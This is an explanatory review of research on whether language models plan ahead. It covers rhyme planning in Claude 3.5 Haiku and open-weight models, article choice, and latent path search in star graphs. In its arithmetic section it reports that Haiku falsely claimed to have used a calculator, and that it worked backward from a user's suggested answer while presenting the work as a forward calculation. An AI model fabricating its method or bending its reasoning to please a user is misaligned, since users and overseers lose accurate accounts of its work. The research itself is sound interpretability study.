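Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may sometimes improvise. The 25-poem test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers supplied the planned word themselves. The test shows that Haiku can write towards a word supplied at the newline, but it doesn't measure how often Haiku plans a word there on its own.

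The researchers' wider method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming that the mechanisms are typical. The replacement model adds uncertainty, because Ameisen and colleagues found that its response to an edit resembled the original model's one layer later but diverged from it over subsequent layers. Outside Anthropic, the evidence from open models is mixed. *What's the Plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many of them, while Jacopin found no plan at the newline in four small ones.

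A more basic gap is that the graph takes the attention patterns from the original model as given. It can show that information moved from the newline to the last word, but not why the model attended to the newline. For some prompts, this omits nearly everything of interest. When Haiku completes a sentence about "Aunt Sally" by repeating her name, the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not how the model selected that earlier word.

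*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for filling this gap. The strength of attention between two tokens depends on the features at both, so the method breaks it down into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. The paper applies the method to the "Aunt Sally" sentence and several others, but not to the couplet.

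In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found an attention head in Haiku, one of the units that carry out attention in a layer, that matches the sounds of line endings. In their example, the head attends from "gleam" to the newline that followed "dream", because both words have the same vowel sound, and makes another newline more likely. This helps explain how the model detects that a rhyme is complete and the line can end, but not how it chose the rhyming word.

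### Whether two candidate rhymes amount to a comparison

The couplet shows the first of the four marks of planning, in that the model represents an outcome. The "rabbit" features are active before the model writes the line, and changing them changes how the line ends.

The second mark, predictions that depend on the action, is harder to apply to a poem because the immediate result of each action is certain. Adding "like" to "His hunger was" always gives "His hunger was like", so the probability $\hat{P}$ of that next state in the planning formula is 1. The difficulty is in estimating the value $V$, which is how well a line that starts this way can still end. That would require predicting possible continuations, including the model's own later choices. This could be called a world model of text, but it would be very different from predicting how a computer will respond to a command or a person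 to a message.

The experiments do not reveal such predictions. They show that having "rabbit" as a target influences the model's choice of "like", but a learned association could explain this. Sentences that compare a hungry person to an animal usually contain "like a", so a model with "rabbit" as its target might favour "like" because that word tends to precede such endings. It would then be following a model-free policy in which the target is part of the situation. To show that the model predicts the outcome of choosing a word, researchers would have to find a representation of where the line is heading if the next word is "like", and a different one if the next word is something else.

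Lindsey and colleagues make their strongest claim about the third mark, the comparison of alternatives. They argue that the model does more than predict its own future output, because it considers several possible endings, and nudging it towards one of them changes what it writes. Two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", are indeed active on the newline. But a language model also assigns probabilities to thousands of words whenever it chooses its next token, and few people would call that weighing up outcomes. The model may choose "rabbit" simply because carrots and hunger activate it more strongly than they activate "habit". When researchers suppress "rabbit", the model ends the line with "habit" instead.

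As with the two lines of play in Cruz's work on Leela, each candidate word may promote its own ending, with no comparison between them before the final probabilities. Competing routes in the Sokoban network suppress each other, but Lindsey and colleagues do not describe "rabbit" and "habit" doing so. They leave open how a model would represent more complex plans, which can't each have their own feature.

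The injected words give another reason to doubt that the model checks its chosen ending against the aim of writing a rhyming couplet. Such a check should have rejected "green", but the model wrote a line about a meadow that ended with it. The edit may have been too strong for any check to overcome, and a check might have worked in some of the 30% of cases where injection failed. But the simplest reading is that sound and topic determine which candidates become active, and the strongest then acts as a fixed target for the rest of the line.

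A version of the devaluation test could help settle this. Researchers could ask for a couplet that avoids animals and check whether "rabbit" is still active at the newline. If it is, but the model ends the line with "habit", they could look for whatever represents the conflict with the request and remove it. If the model then went back to "rabbit", that would suggest it had judged the two endings on their merits. So far, the fourth mark is only partly met. The relative strength of the candidates determines the line, but nobody has shown that this strength reflects a judgement about how each line would turn out.

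### Working backward from a suggested answer

The same paper contains a second case of backward planning, in arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't compute this cosine directly. Without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku then wrote a solution in which the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, features for the suggested "4" combined with features for dividing by 5 to produce "0.8" before Haiku wrote the multiplication. Haiku had worked backwards from the answer to the step that would yield it, then presented the result as if it had calculated forwards.

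When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. They also changed the suggested answer, and the written solution consistently arrived at the new one. For comparison, they used the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can solve. The model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, although its output sometimes included second-guessing.

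This case meets the second mark more fully than the couplet does. Dividing by 5 is useful only because the next step will multiply by 5, so the circuit uses a specific relation between an intermediate number and the result it leads to. That relation is a rule of arithmetic the model had learned, and a different intermediate number would have changed the answer predictably. The Sokoban network does something similar when it builds a path backward from a target.

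The arithmetic case is weaker on the third mark. The user supplied the only target, and the graph shows no rival answer. The model could have refused the hint or admitted that it could not compute the cosine, and it might have chosen between those responses by comparing their consequences. But that choice depends on why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for flattering the user or for using hints may be involved, but their graph cannot show this because it treats attention as fixed.

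## Tests for the same planning in open-weight models

Only Anthropic can edit Claude's activations, so nobody outside the company can repeat its rhyme experiments on the same model. Other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and alter. The models discussed here are Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They range from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), usually written 0.6B and 70B.

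The results from 2026 seem to contradict one another, largely because the teams made their edits in different places and counted different things as a plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues, in *What's the Plan?*, call implicit planning universal in models from 1B parameters upwards. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that models up to 14B rarely plan several tokens ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested fourteen models and found that only one used rhyme information stored at the line break. Jacopin found no plan at the line break in four small models.

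| Study | Models | Where the edit went | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | The rhyme, in larger models, but with little sign of preparation for it |
| *What's the Plan?* | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word, or line break | From the last word, the rhyme and some wording before it; from the line break, clearly so in two model types |
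| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word, or line break | From the line break, the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B only |
| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Every token in turn | From the line break, the next word but not the rhyme |

### A readable future word is not yet a plan

Probes provide the weakest kind of evidence. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on models' activations at the end of a prompt, before the response began. The probes predicted properties of the whole response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, the character a story would introduce and the answer to a multiple-choice question. Dong and colleagues concluded that the models were planning their responses.

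Hanna and Ameisen object that an output can be predictable without planning. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is predictable many tokens ahead, but it has no goal. They therefore require that the same representation cause both the later word (forward planning) and the earlier words that make it fit (backward planning).

Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning without backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

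Hanna and Ameisen then tested a case like the story characters. They gave models the first sentence of a simple children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. A probe on the prompt's last token predicted which of the four most common animals would appear. For Llama 3 8B, it reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 means every case found and no false identifications. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and kept the original animal over 70% of the time.

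The swap covered only one token, so it might not have affected a choice of animal that depended on several tokens of the story. The result still shows that what the probe read at that token had little influence on the outcome. The sentences also showed no sign of backward planning. In "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", the words before "fox" would suit many other animals.

### Why models store information they will need later

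Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, offer two explanations for why probes can read later words from a model's hidden states. Under pre-caching, the model computes information because it will be useful for later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. Under breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later. A probe would succeed under either explanation.

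Training can encourage either. When a model predicts a token badly, training adjusts the computation at that token and also the computation at earlier tokens that fed into it. The gradient, which gives the direction of the adjustment, is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss, or prediction error, at token $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at token $i$. The terms with $j=i$ improve the present prediction. The terms with $j>i$ improve later predictions by changing earlier computations, and these are what encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues removed them, which they call myopic training, and compared the resulting models with ordinary ones.

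The first experiment used an artificial task in which a small model had to start a calculation at earlier tokens to finish it in time. In one version, the error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

On ordinary text, the difference between normal and myopic training was small. GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of context, although its training did not reward preparing for later tokens. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

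Pre-caching is not the same as planning, because a model can store an intermediate result without representing any goal. A plan can also be a breadcrumb, since it can help with the current prediction as well as later ones. If a model represents "accountant" before choosing between "a" and "an", that representation helps it predict both the article and the noun. All backward planning has this double use, because the planned word has to affect the words before it. Wu and colleagues measured how much models prepare for later predictions even when this makes the current prediction worse, so a small gap doesn't rule out the kind of plans Hanna and Ameisen were looking for.

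### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires a model to plan only two words ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the expected continuation is "an accountant". A model can choose the right article only if it has some information about the noun. The researchers assembled 458 such descriptions of professions and objects and gave them to Qwen-3 models of different sizes.

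All the models did well when the answer began with "a", the more common article. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", so they failed whenever the noun needed "an". The 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80% of them right.

Small models sometimes worked out the answer, but it did not influence the words they wrote before it. In a related task, a prompt described five dogs, said that four had left, and continued with "Now there". Small models could produce the sentence "there are 1 dog", in which the number is correct but the verb does not agree with it.

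Using transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. These activated other features that promote "an". To test the connection, they set the features for the planned word to zero where a model had answered correctly, which made "an" less likely. Where the model had failed, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

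The amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models. Far fewer features for the planned word were active when these models got "an" wrong than when they got it right, so they seem to have much of the mechanism but often fail to activate it. Neither edit had much effect when the correct article was "a", which a model can choose by default.

Most of the "accountant" feature's influence on "an" passes through intermediate features, so the feature does not simply promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. When the researchers changed the feature while holding all the other features fixed, the effects were much weaker, and amplification did harm as often as it helped. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that is harder to argue for "is 1" in the sentence about dogs, where the researchers found a similar mechanism.

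Maar and colleagues found a related effect in all 23 of their models without using transcoders. They averaged the activations near the end of questions whose answer was, say, "eye", did the same for "heart", and used the difference to steer the model:

$$s=1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{heart}}-\bar{x}_{\text{eye}})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is an average activation at one layer and one token. Adding $s$ at that layer and token in a question about eyes made "heart" a more common answer. It also made "a" more common and "an" less common, even though the article comes before the noun.

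One example from Gemma 3 27B helps to distinguish planning an answer from only changing the grammar. The prompt said there had been seven keys and four were lost. When the researchers steered the model towards the answer "1", it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they instead added "is" to the prompt, it never answered "1". The steering must have changed something about the number as well as the verb.

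These results are good evidence that the models plan backward over a very short distance, but they don't show that the models compare outcomes. Someone who handles financial records could be called "an accountant" or "a bookkeeper". A model that compared outcomes would represent both nouns, assess what each article would allow it to write, and choose between the articles. The known circuit may only select a noun and apply a learned rule about its article.

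The ability also does not extend to every similar task. When Qwen-3 models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", each got fewer than 60% of the "la" cases right, and few features for the planned noun were active. Results were better in Chinese, where nouns take particular measure words, much as English has "loaf" for bread. Changing the planned noun produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, though the test used only ten sentences.

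### How Qwen finds its rhymes

A couplet gives a model more room to plan. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines and had the Qwen-3 models write a second line for each. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but its mechanism looked different from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The rhyme had little influence on most of the line Qwen wrote. Near the end, features became active that usually appear shortly before a line of poetry ends. These caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. In one example, the first line ended in "stayed", and the model retrieved that sound before writing "laid".

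The researchers tested this account by amplifying the "near the end" features at the start of the second line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two tokens early. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed the same features, the larger models rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme sounds at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. This steering made the 14B model switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the new line and the original one, then had the steered model complete each. If the new line had been building towards the new rhyme, it should have been easier to finish with that rhyme than the original line. It was no easier, even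 though the steering had changed the words in the middle.

This test may have missed some preparation because the steering stayed on while the model filled in the missing word. A strong push towards the new rhyme could have hidden a small difference between the two lines. Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

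In simple stories, steering the model with features linked to a chosen word sometimes led it to write a phrase that prepared for that word, such as "had a recurring dream". Only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the chosen word, made sense up to that point and included such a phrase.

### A more favourable test of backward planning

*What's the Plan?* uses a different measure. The researchers took couplets whose second line a model had written for a particular rhyme, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to supply the missing word. Without the first line, the model had no rhyme to match, so any tendency to return to the original rhyme had to come from the rest of the second line.

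In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". A reader who saw only "Soaring above bathed in a golden" might well guess "light".

The study covered ten groups of rhyming words. For each group, each model generated 50 endings for each of 20 opening lines, making 1,000 couplets. All 23 models restored the right kind of rhyme more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering did about as well as unsteered ones, so steering had affected the wording as well as the final rhyme.

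This is evidence of backward planning, but it requires preparing only the last few words, not the whole line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry rhyme information into the second line and usually affect the output near that line's end. In four couplets, copying the steered activity of these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations, such as "every trick" and "sun and rain". These results fit Hanna and Ameisen's finding of local preparation for phrases such as "in the night".

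The plans also specified a sound more reliably than a particular word. When the researchers tried to make a model end a line with "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, the word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had features for individual candidate words.

### Why the position of the edit matters

Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model they tested by steering at the last word of the first line. This shows that the models use the information there, but they could do so without choosing a rhyme in advance. If the first line ends in "wing", for example, a model could generate most of the second line without a planned rhyme and attend to "wing" only when it reaches the last word. Altering the representation of "wing" would then change the ending in much the same way as changing the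 word in the prompt.

Intervening at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own, so an edit there can change the rhyme only if the model later uses information from that position. In *What's the Plan?*, these edits worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui directly tested the difference between information a model stores and information it uses. They trained probes at the line break, on average eight tokens before the rhyming word, to predict the coming rhyme. The probes did far better than on ordinary text, where predicting a word eight tokens ahead was no more accurate than guessing common words. They were clearly more accurate at the line break than at the next position in the largest Qwen and Llama models and in Gemma 3 models of every size. In Gemma 3, this gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B, on a scale where 1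 is perfect accuracy.

Ma and Rui then used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at the line break from one run into the other and checked whether the second line's rhyme changed. Copying the activations at every layer at once changed Gemma 3 27B's rhyme in 67% of samples, while no other model exceeded 7%. Llama 3.1 70B's rhyme changed in only 2% of samples, compared with 75% when the researchers edited the last word. The probe could predict the coming rhyme from Llama's activations at the line break, but Llama did not rely on that information there.

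In Gemma 3 27B, edits to the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of their effect around layer 30. Edits at the line break then became effective, peaking at layer 33, where they redirected 63% of samples. Ma and Rui traced this change to five attention heads that move rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Changing only the information these heads moved redirected 57% of samples, about 90% of the peak effect. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

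The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the peak is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Each prompt supplied the first few words of the second line, and Ma and Rui did not test whether the model's remaining words led up to the new rhyme. The five heads may carry only the required sound, with the model choosing the rhyming word when it reaches the end of the line.

Gemma 3 27B does not rely only on the line break either. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to it, the model could still rhyme by using the last word, and it could also rhyme using the line break alone. Rhyming broke down only when they blocked both.

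### A correction and two stricter tests

An earlier result in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) shows why finding one token position where an edit works is not enough. Jacopin applied edits to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B one token at a time. One prompt ended with "And found a hidden passage", so the model had only the final word left to add. Injecting a feature for "around" at the last token raised that word's probability from almost zero to 46%. The same edit had almost no effect at any other token.

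The first version of the paper described this as a replication of Anthropic's planning result, but a correction in July 2026 narrowed the claim. In the two small models, the position that affected the rhyme was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, whereas in Claude it was the line break at the start of the line. According to the correction, the line break had no causal effect on the rhyme in the small models.

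Jacopin later found that even random features tended to have their greatest effect at the last token, where an edit directly affects the next prediction. A single sharp peak just before the word that changes is therefore poor evidence of planning. Claude's peak is stronger evidence because it occurs several words before the rhyme.

The original prompts had also left the models almost nothing to plan, so Jacopin had three of the models write the whole final line and edited the line break before it. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not reliably change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "Around" is the injected word and "out" keeps the original rhyme.

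These features may have missed a plan that the model stored in another form. To test this, Jacopin replaced Gemma 2 2B's entire state at the line break with its state from a poem that was identical except for the word to rhyme with. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected an effect if the swap had redirected the rhyme in 1.4% of lines.

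This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not use a rhyme plan at the line break in these poems. It is only weak evidence about larger models, and Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

Jacopin also criticises how *What's the Plan?* compares models. The paper multiplied every steering vector by the same number, but the vectors differed greatly in size between models. The edits may therefore have differed in strength, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret. The difference between the last word and the line break is better supported, because Ma and Rui found the same pattern by swapping activations, which doesn't require choosing a steering strength.

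### What larger models and different training might add

Several of these abilities improve with model size. The 14B Qwen model was the smallest to use "an" reliably, and larger Qwen models were better at adopting an injected rhyme. Rhyme information was also easier to read at the line break in larger models. At least some larger models therefore probably plan better over short distances.

But size alone does not explain the results. The line break influences the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but apparently not in Llama 3.1 70B. Maar and colleagues compared rhyming with question answering and found that even one model may use different mechanisms for different tasks. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of problem, where planning improves their predictions enough to justify the capacity it uses.

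The open models tested were also much smaller than the largest systems. Only Ma and Rui tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and they did not measure backward planning. Anthropic's experiment on the newer Claude Opus 4.6 used one couplet and did not measure how well the intermediate words prepared for the ending. We therefore can't infer from the scale trend how far ahead today's strongest models plan.

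Hanna and Ameisen offer a possible reason why planning develops late. During initial training, a language model predicts the next word of text that someone else has written. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", training penalises the mistake but then supplies the correct "an", so the model does not have to continue from its own error. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has generated itself, so an early mistake can spoil the rewarded result. This may create more pressure to plan.

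The suggestion is plausible, but Hanna and Ameisen did not test it. They compared Qwen's base models, which have had only the initial training, with instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned versions were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" but slightly worse at choosing between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on rhyme planning. Neither comparison separates the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of other changes in training.

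A better test would train two copies of the same model, one with rewards for complete couplets and the other to predict the words of good couplets, and then compare how each prepares for its rhymes. Researchers would need to keep the models from writing down candidate rhymes first, since reinforcement learning might otherwise improve written plans without changing latent planning.

Next-token training can also teach a model to prepare further ahead when doing so helps with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a network's early computation contained about the tokens it would later produce. In one task based on a formal grammar, most of this information concerned the next few tokens. In another task, where working backwards from the end was useful, much more of it concerned later tokens. These measurements don't show whether the network used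 the information. But they suggest that couplets may understate how far ahead a model can learn to prepare, because a model can often write an acceptable second line without choosing the rhyme until near the end.

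## Finding a path through a graph without writing any steps

Puzzles about graphs (networks of numbered, connected nodes) are a more direct test than couplets of how far ahead a model can look. The experimenter sets the number of steps in the solution, and the model has to answer without writing anything first.

### Why the first move depends on the whole path

A star-shaped graph has node 7 at its centre and three branches. One branch runs from 7 through 2 and 9 to 4, another through 5 and 1 to 8, and the last through 3 and 6 to 0. The model receives the graph only as a list of its nine connections in random order, "9 4, 7 5, 0 6, 2 7, 1 8, 3 6, 2 9, 7 3, 5 1", and has to name the first node on the way from 7 to 8.

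The candidates, 2, 3 and 5, look the same from the centre because each has two connections and starts a branch of the same length, and the numbers are arbitrary. The model has to work back from the target, node 8. Node 8 is connected only to 1, 1 is also connected to 5, and 5 is connected to the centre, so the answer is 5. Naming the target's neighbour would work if each branch had two nodes, but here it gives 1. Guessing among the three candidates works a third of the time.

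On less regular graphs, a model can do well without searching. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) found that models answering directly relied heavily on the number of connections leading into each candidate answer. In a star graph, this number is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't help a model choose between them.

### How deep the models could look

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested models on stars with two, three, four, five or ten branches. They define depth as the number of connections between the centre and the target, so the star above has depth three. They trained a fresh copy of each model on graphs of a single size and corrected only its choice of first node. The model never saw the intermediate steps and could not practise on easier graphs.

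Guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer branches, so the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of branches. A skill of 0 means chance accuracy, and 1 means perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model has "latent planning capacity" at a given depth if it beats chance for at least one number of branches, by a margin that guessing would reach no more than once in 100,000 tests. This is a low bar, since 26 correct answers on 100 test graphs with ten branches are enough.

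| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned (trained further on the task) | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer solved graphs of depth three perfectly with up to five branches, but failed at depth four with any number of branches. Increasing its layers from 8 to 32 did not help. Qwen 2.5-7B, which is thousands of times larger, handled ten branches but still got no deeper than three.

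The scores near the limit are erratic. At depth five, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four or five branches and no better than chance with two, three or ten. If depth alone determined success, two branches should have been at least as easy as five. It seems that models learn the strategy on some training runs but not others, so the exact limits may depend partly on luck. GPT-4o's limit is also less certain because its fine-tuning used only 100 graphs for each size, compared with 2,000 or 10,000 for the Qwen models.

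OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues turned off its hidden reasoning and tested it with examples in the prompt. Its average skill was 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six. It beat chance at depth seven but not at depth eight. GPT-5.4's original training may have included similar problems, so this result does not show that it discovered the strategy from the examples.

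### Why the strategy is hard to discover

In an earlier study, *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained models on up to 200,000 star graphs to write the whole path from the centre to the target. But on new star graphs, the models did no better than picking a branch at random.

The cause was a shortcut in the training. During training, a language model predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it. In the star above, a model that has just seen "7, 5" can find the next node by looking up the other connection of 5. This works for every node except the first, so the model quickly learns to look up connections instead of looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans" cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. To confirm that the models were using this shortcut, they started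 them on a randomly chosen branch. The models followed it to the end almost every time, whether or not it led to the target.

The first node is then the only part of the answer that could train the model to search, and it gives very little guidance. Suppose the solution takes five operations and the model could learn any of ten operations at each step. There are 100,000 combinations, and only the correct one predicts the first node better than chance. A model that has learned four of the five correct operations gets the same score as one that has learned none, so training can't improve it gradually. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a version of this argument under simplifying assumptions.

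The training curves in *The Depth Ceiling* fit this explanation. The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which raised its accuracy to chance. It then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began memorising the training graphs. Xu and colleagues asked only for the first node, so the models could not use the shortcut from the earlier study, but they faced the same difficulty. The models' success at depth three shows that the search is possible when the path is short enough, a case the earlier study did not examine.

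Changing the training removes much of the difficulty. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had models write the path in reverse, starting from the target, even models trained from scratch could learn the task. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several tokens at once also succeeds on star graphs, while ordinary training stays at 50% accuracy with two branches. The paper also tested trees that fork at every node, where looking up the next connection is not enough to choose the next step. Ordinary training began to work on these trees and improved with more data and larger models.

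### Carrying out a strategy that training did not find

A model may be able to carry out a strategy that it could not have discovered. Xu and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned directly on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never beat chance. Yet some models that had learned the strategy on graphs of depth five could apply it at depths of up to eight without further training, since deeper graphs only require more repetitions of the same step.

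When the researchers trained the language models to write out the path back from the target, all the models learned the task within about 20 training updates and were almost perfect even at depth twenty. The researchers then trained the small transformer in the same way and gradually removed the written steps. It could eventually solve two-branch graphs of depth six without writing anything, although it had never got beyond depth three without this training.

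Training on a mix of easy and hard problems also works. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers on more varied graphs, in which connections run in one direction and some routes are dead ends. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on them did badly at five steps. They then built a training set with equal numbers of problems at every distance up to 20 steps, designed so that simple heuristics would not help. A model trained on this set was almost perfect at every distance.

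The easy problems let the model build up the strategy gradually. A network that can look two steps ahead already solves some of the training problems, and it solves more once it can look three steps ahead. But the strategy may not extend far beyond the lengths seen in training. A model trained on problems of up to 12 steps could solve those with 13 or 14 steps, but no longer ones.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the distinction. It proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can determine whether two nodes are connected in graphs up to $3^L$ steps across, or nine steps with two layers. The model learns the correct algorithm if most of its training graphs are within that limit, but if they are too large, it learns a rule of thumb based on how many connections each node has.

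The limit found in *The Depth Ceiling* therefore applies mainly to what models learn from one kind of training. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that, after different training, pretrained models could solve star graphs 15 to 18 steps deep, and in some cases 31. Ordinary text also contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so a language model's original training is probably more like Saparov's mixture than Xu's single depth.

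There is still reason to doubt that models will learn to search large graphs this way. Saparov and colleagues found that their transformers became less likely to learn the task as the graphs grew, and larger transformers did no better. Written steps did not solve this either. Xu's result probably differs because each written step in a star graph is a simple lookup, whereas Saparov's models had to choose which part of the graph to explore next.

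### What the search looks like inside

To look for the strategy, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the small transformer's attention to the graph fell on the correct branch. Equal attention to all $k$ branches would give a share of $1/k$. The share was close to $1/k$ whenever the model failed, and substantially higher when it succeeded with three or more branches. With four or five branches, earlier layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes progressively closer to the centre, as they would if the model were tracing the path backwards.

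When the graph had two branches, the successful model showed no such pattern. It may have followed one branch and chosen the other if the first did not reach the target.

The language models' mistakes also suggest backtracking. When Xu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch. The model seems to have traced back from the target and stopped too early.

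Attention patterns show where a model takes information from, but not how it uses that information. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) provide causal evidence in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They trained a similar network, a six-layer transformer, to find paths in trees of 16 nodes, and it solved 99.7% of new trees. In their account, the first layer records which nodes are connected, and each later layer moves one step up from the goal. To test this, they replaced the output of a layer's attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that point on the path. The model performed almost as well on paths of up to five steps, so the replaced output must have carried little that mattered except that node's identity.

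For longer paths, the model traced several sections in parallel and joined them. Saparov and colleagues found that their transformers used a similar method. Each node's activations store the set of nodes it can reach, and each layer merges these sets. If node 1 can reach 3 and node 3 can reach 5, the next layer records that 1 can reach 5. The distance covered can double with each layer, so six layers can handle 20 steps. The researchers used activation patching and found these merges on almost all the examples they tested, but not in an untrained network.

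### Searching a map supplied in the prompt

The prompt includes the star graph, so the model is given the exact result of each move. In the planning formula, $\hat{P}$ is therefore given and is always 0 or 1. The task tests whether the model can search with a supplied world model. Neither success nor failure shows whether the model has learned how its actions affect a computer or a person.

A model can also succeed without comparing alternatives. It can trace back from 8 to 5 without considering where 2 and 3 lead. It represents the outcome and uses its connection to the first move, but it need not predict the result of any move it rejects. The merging method comes closer to the full definition when it runs forwards, because the network then also works out what the rejected moves could reach. Even then, the network does not have to weigh outcomes against each other, because all of them except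 the target are worth the same.

A model can also learn the graph during training. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers on the individual connections in one large star graph and on complete paths for some of its branches, then tested them on the other branches. The prompt contained only the target, so the models had to rely on connections they had memorised. They succeeded on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes and paths of six to ten steps, in some cases perfectly. They succeeded even when the researchers trained them only on the first node of each path, which Bachmann and Nagarajan had found hard for models to learn.

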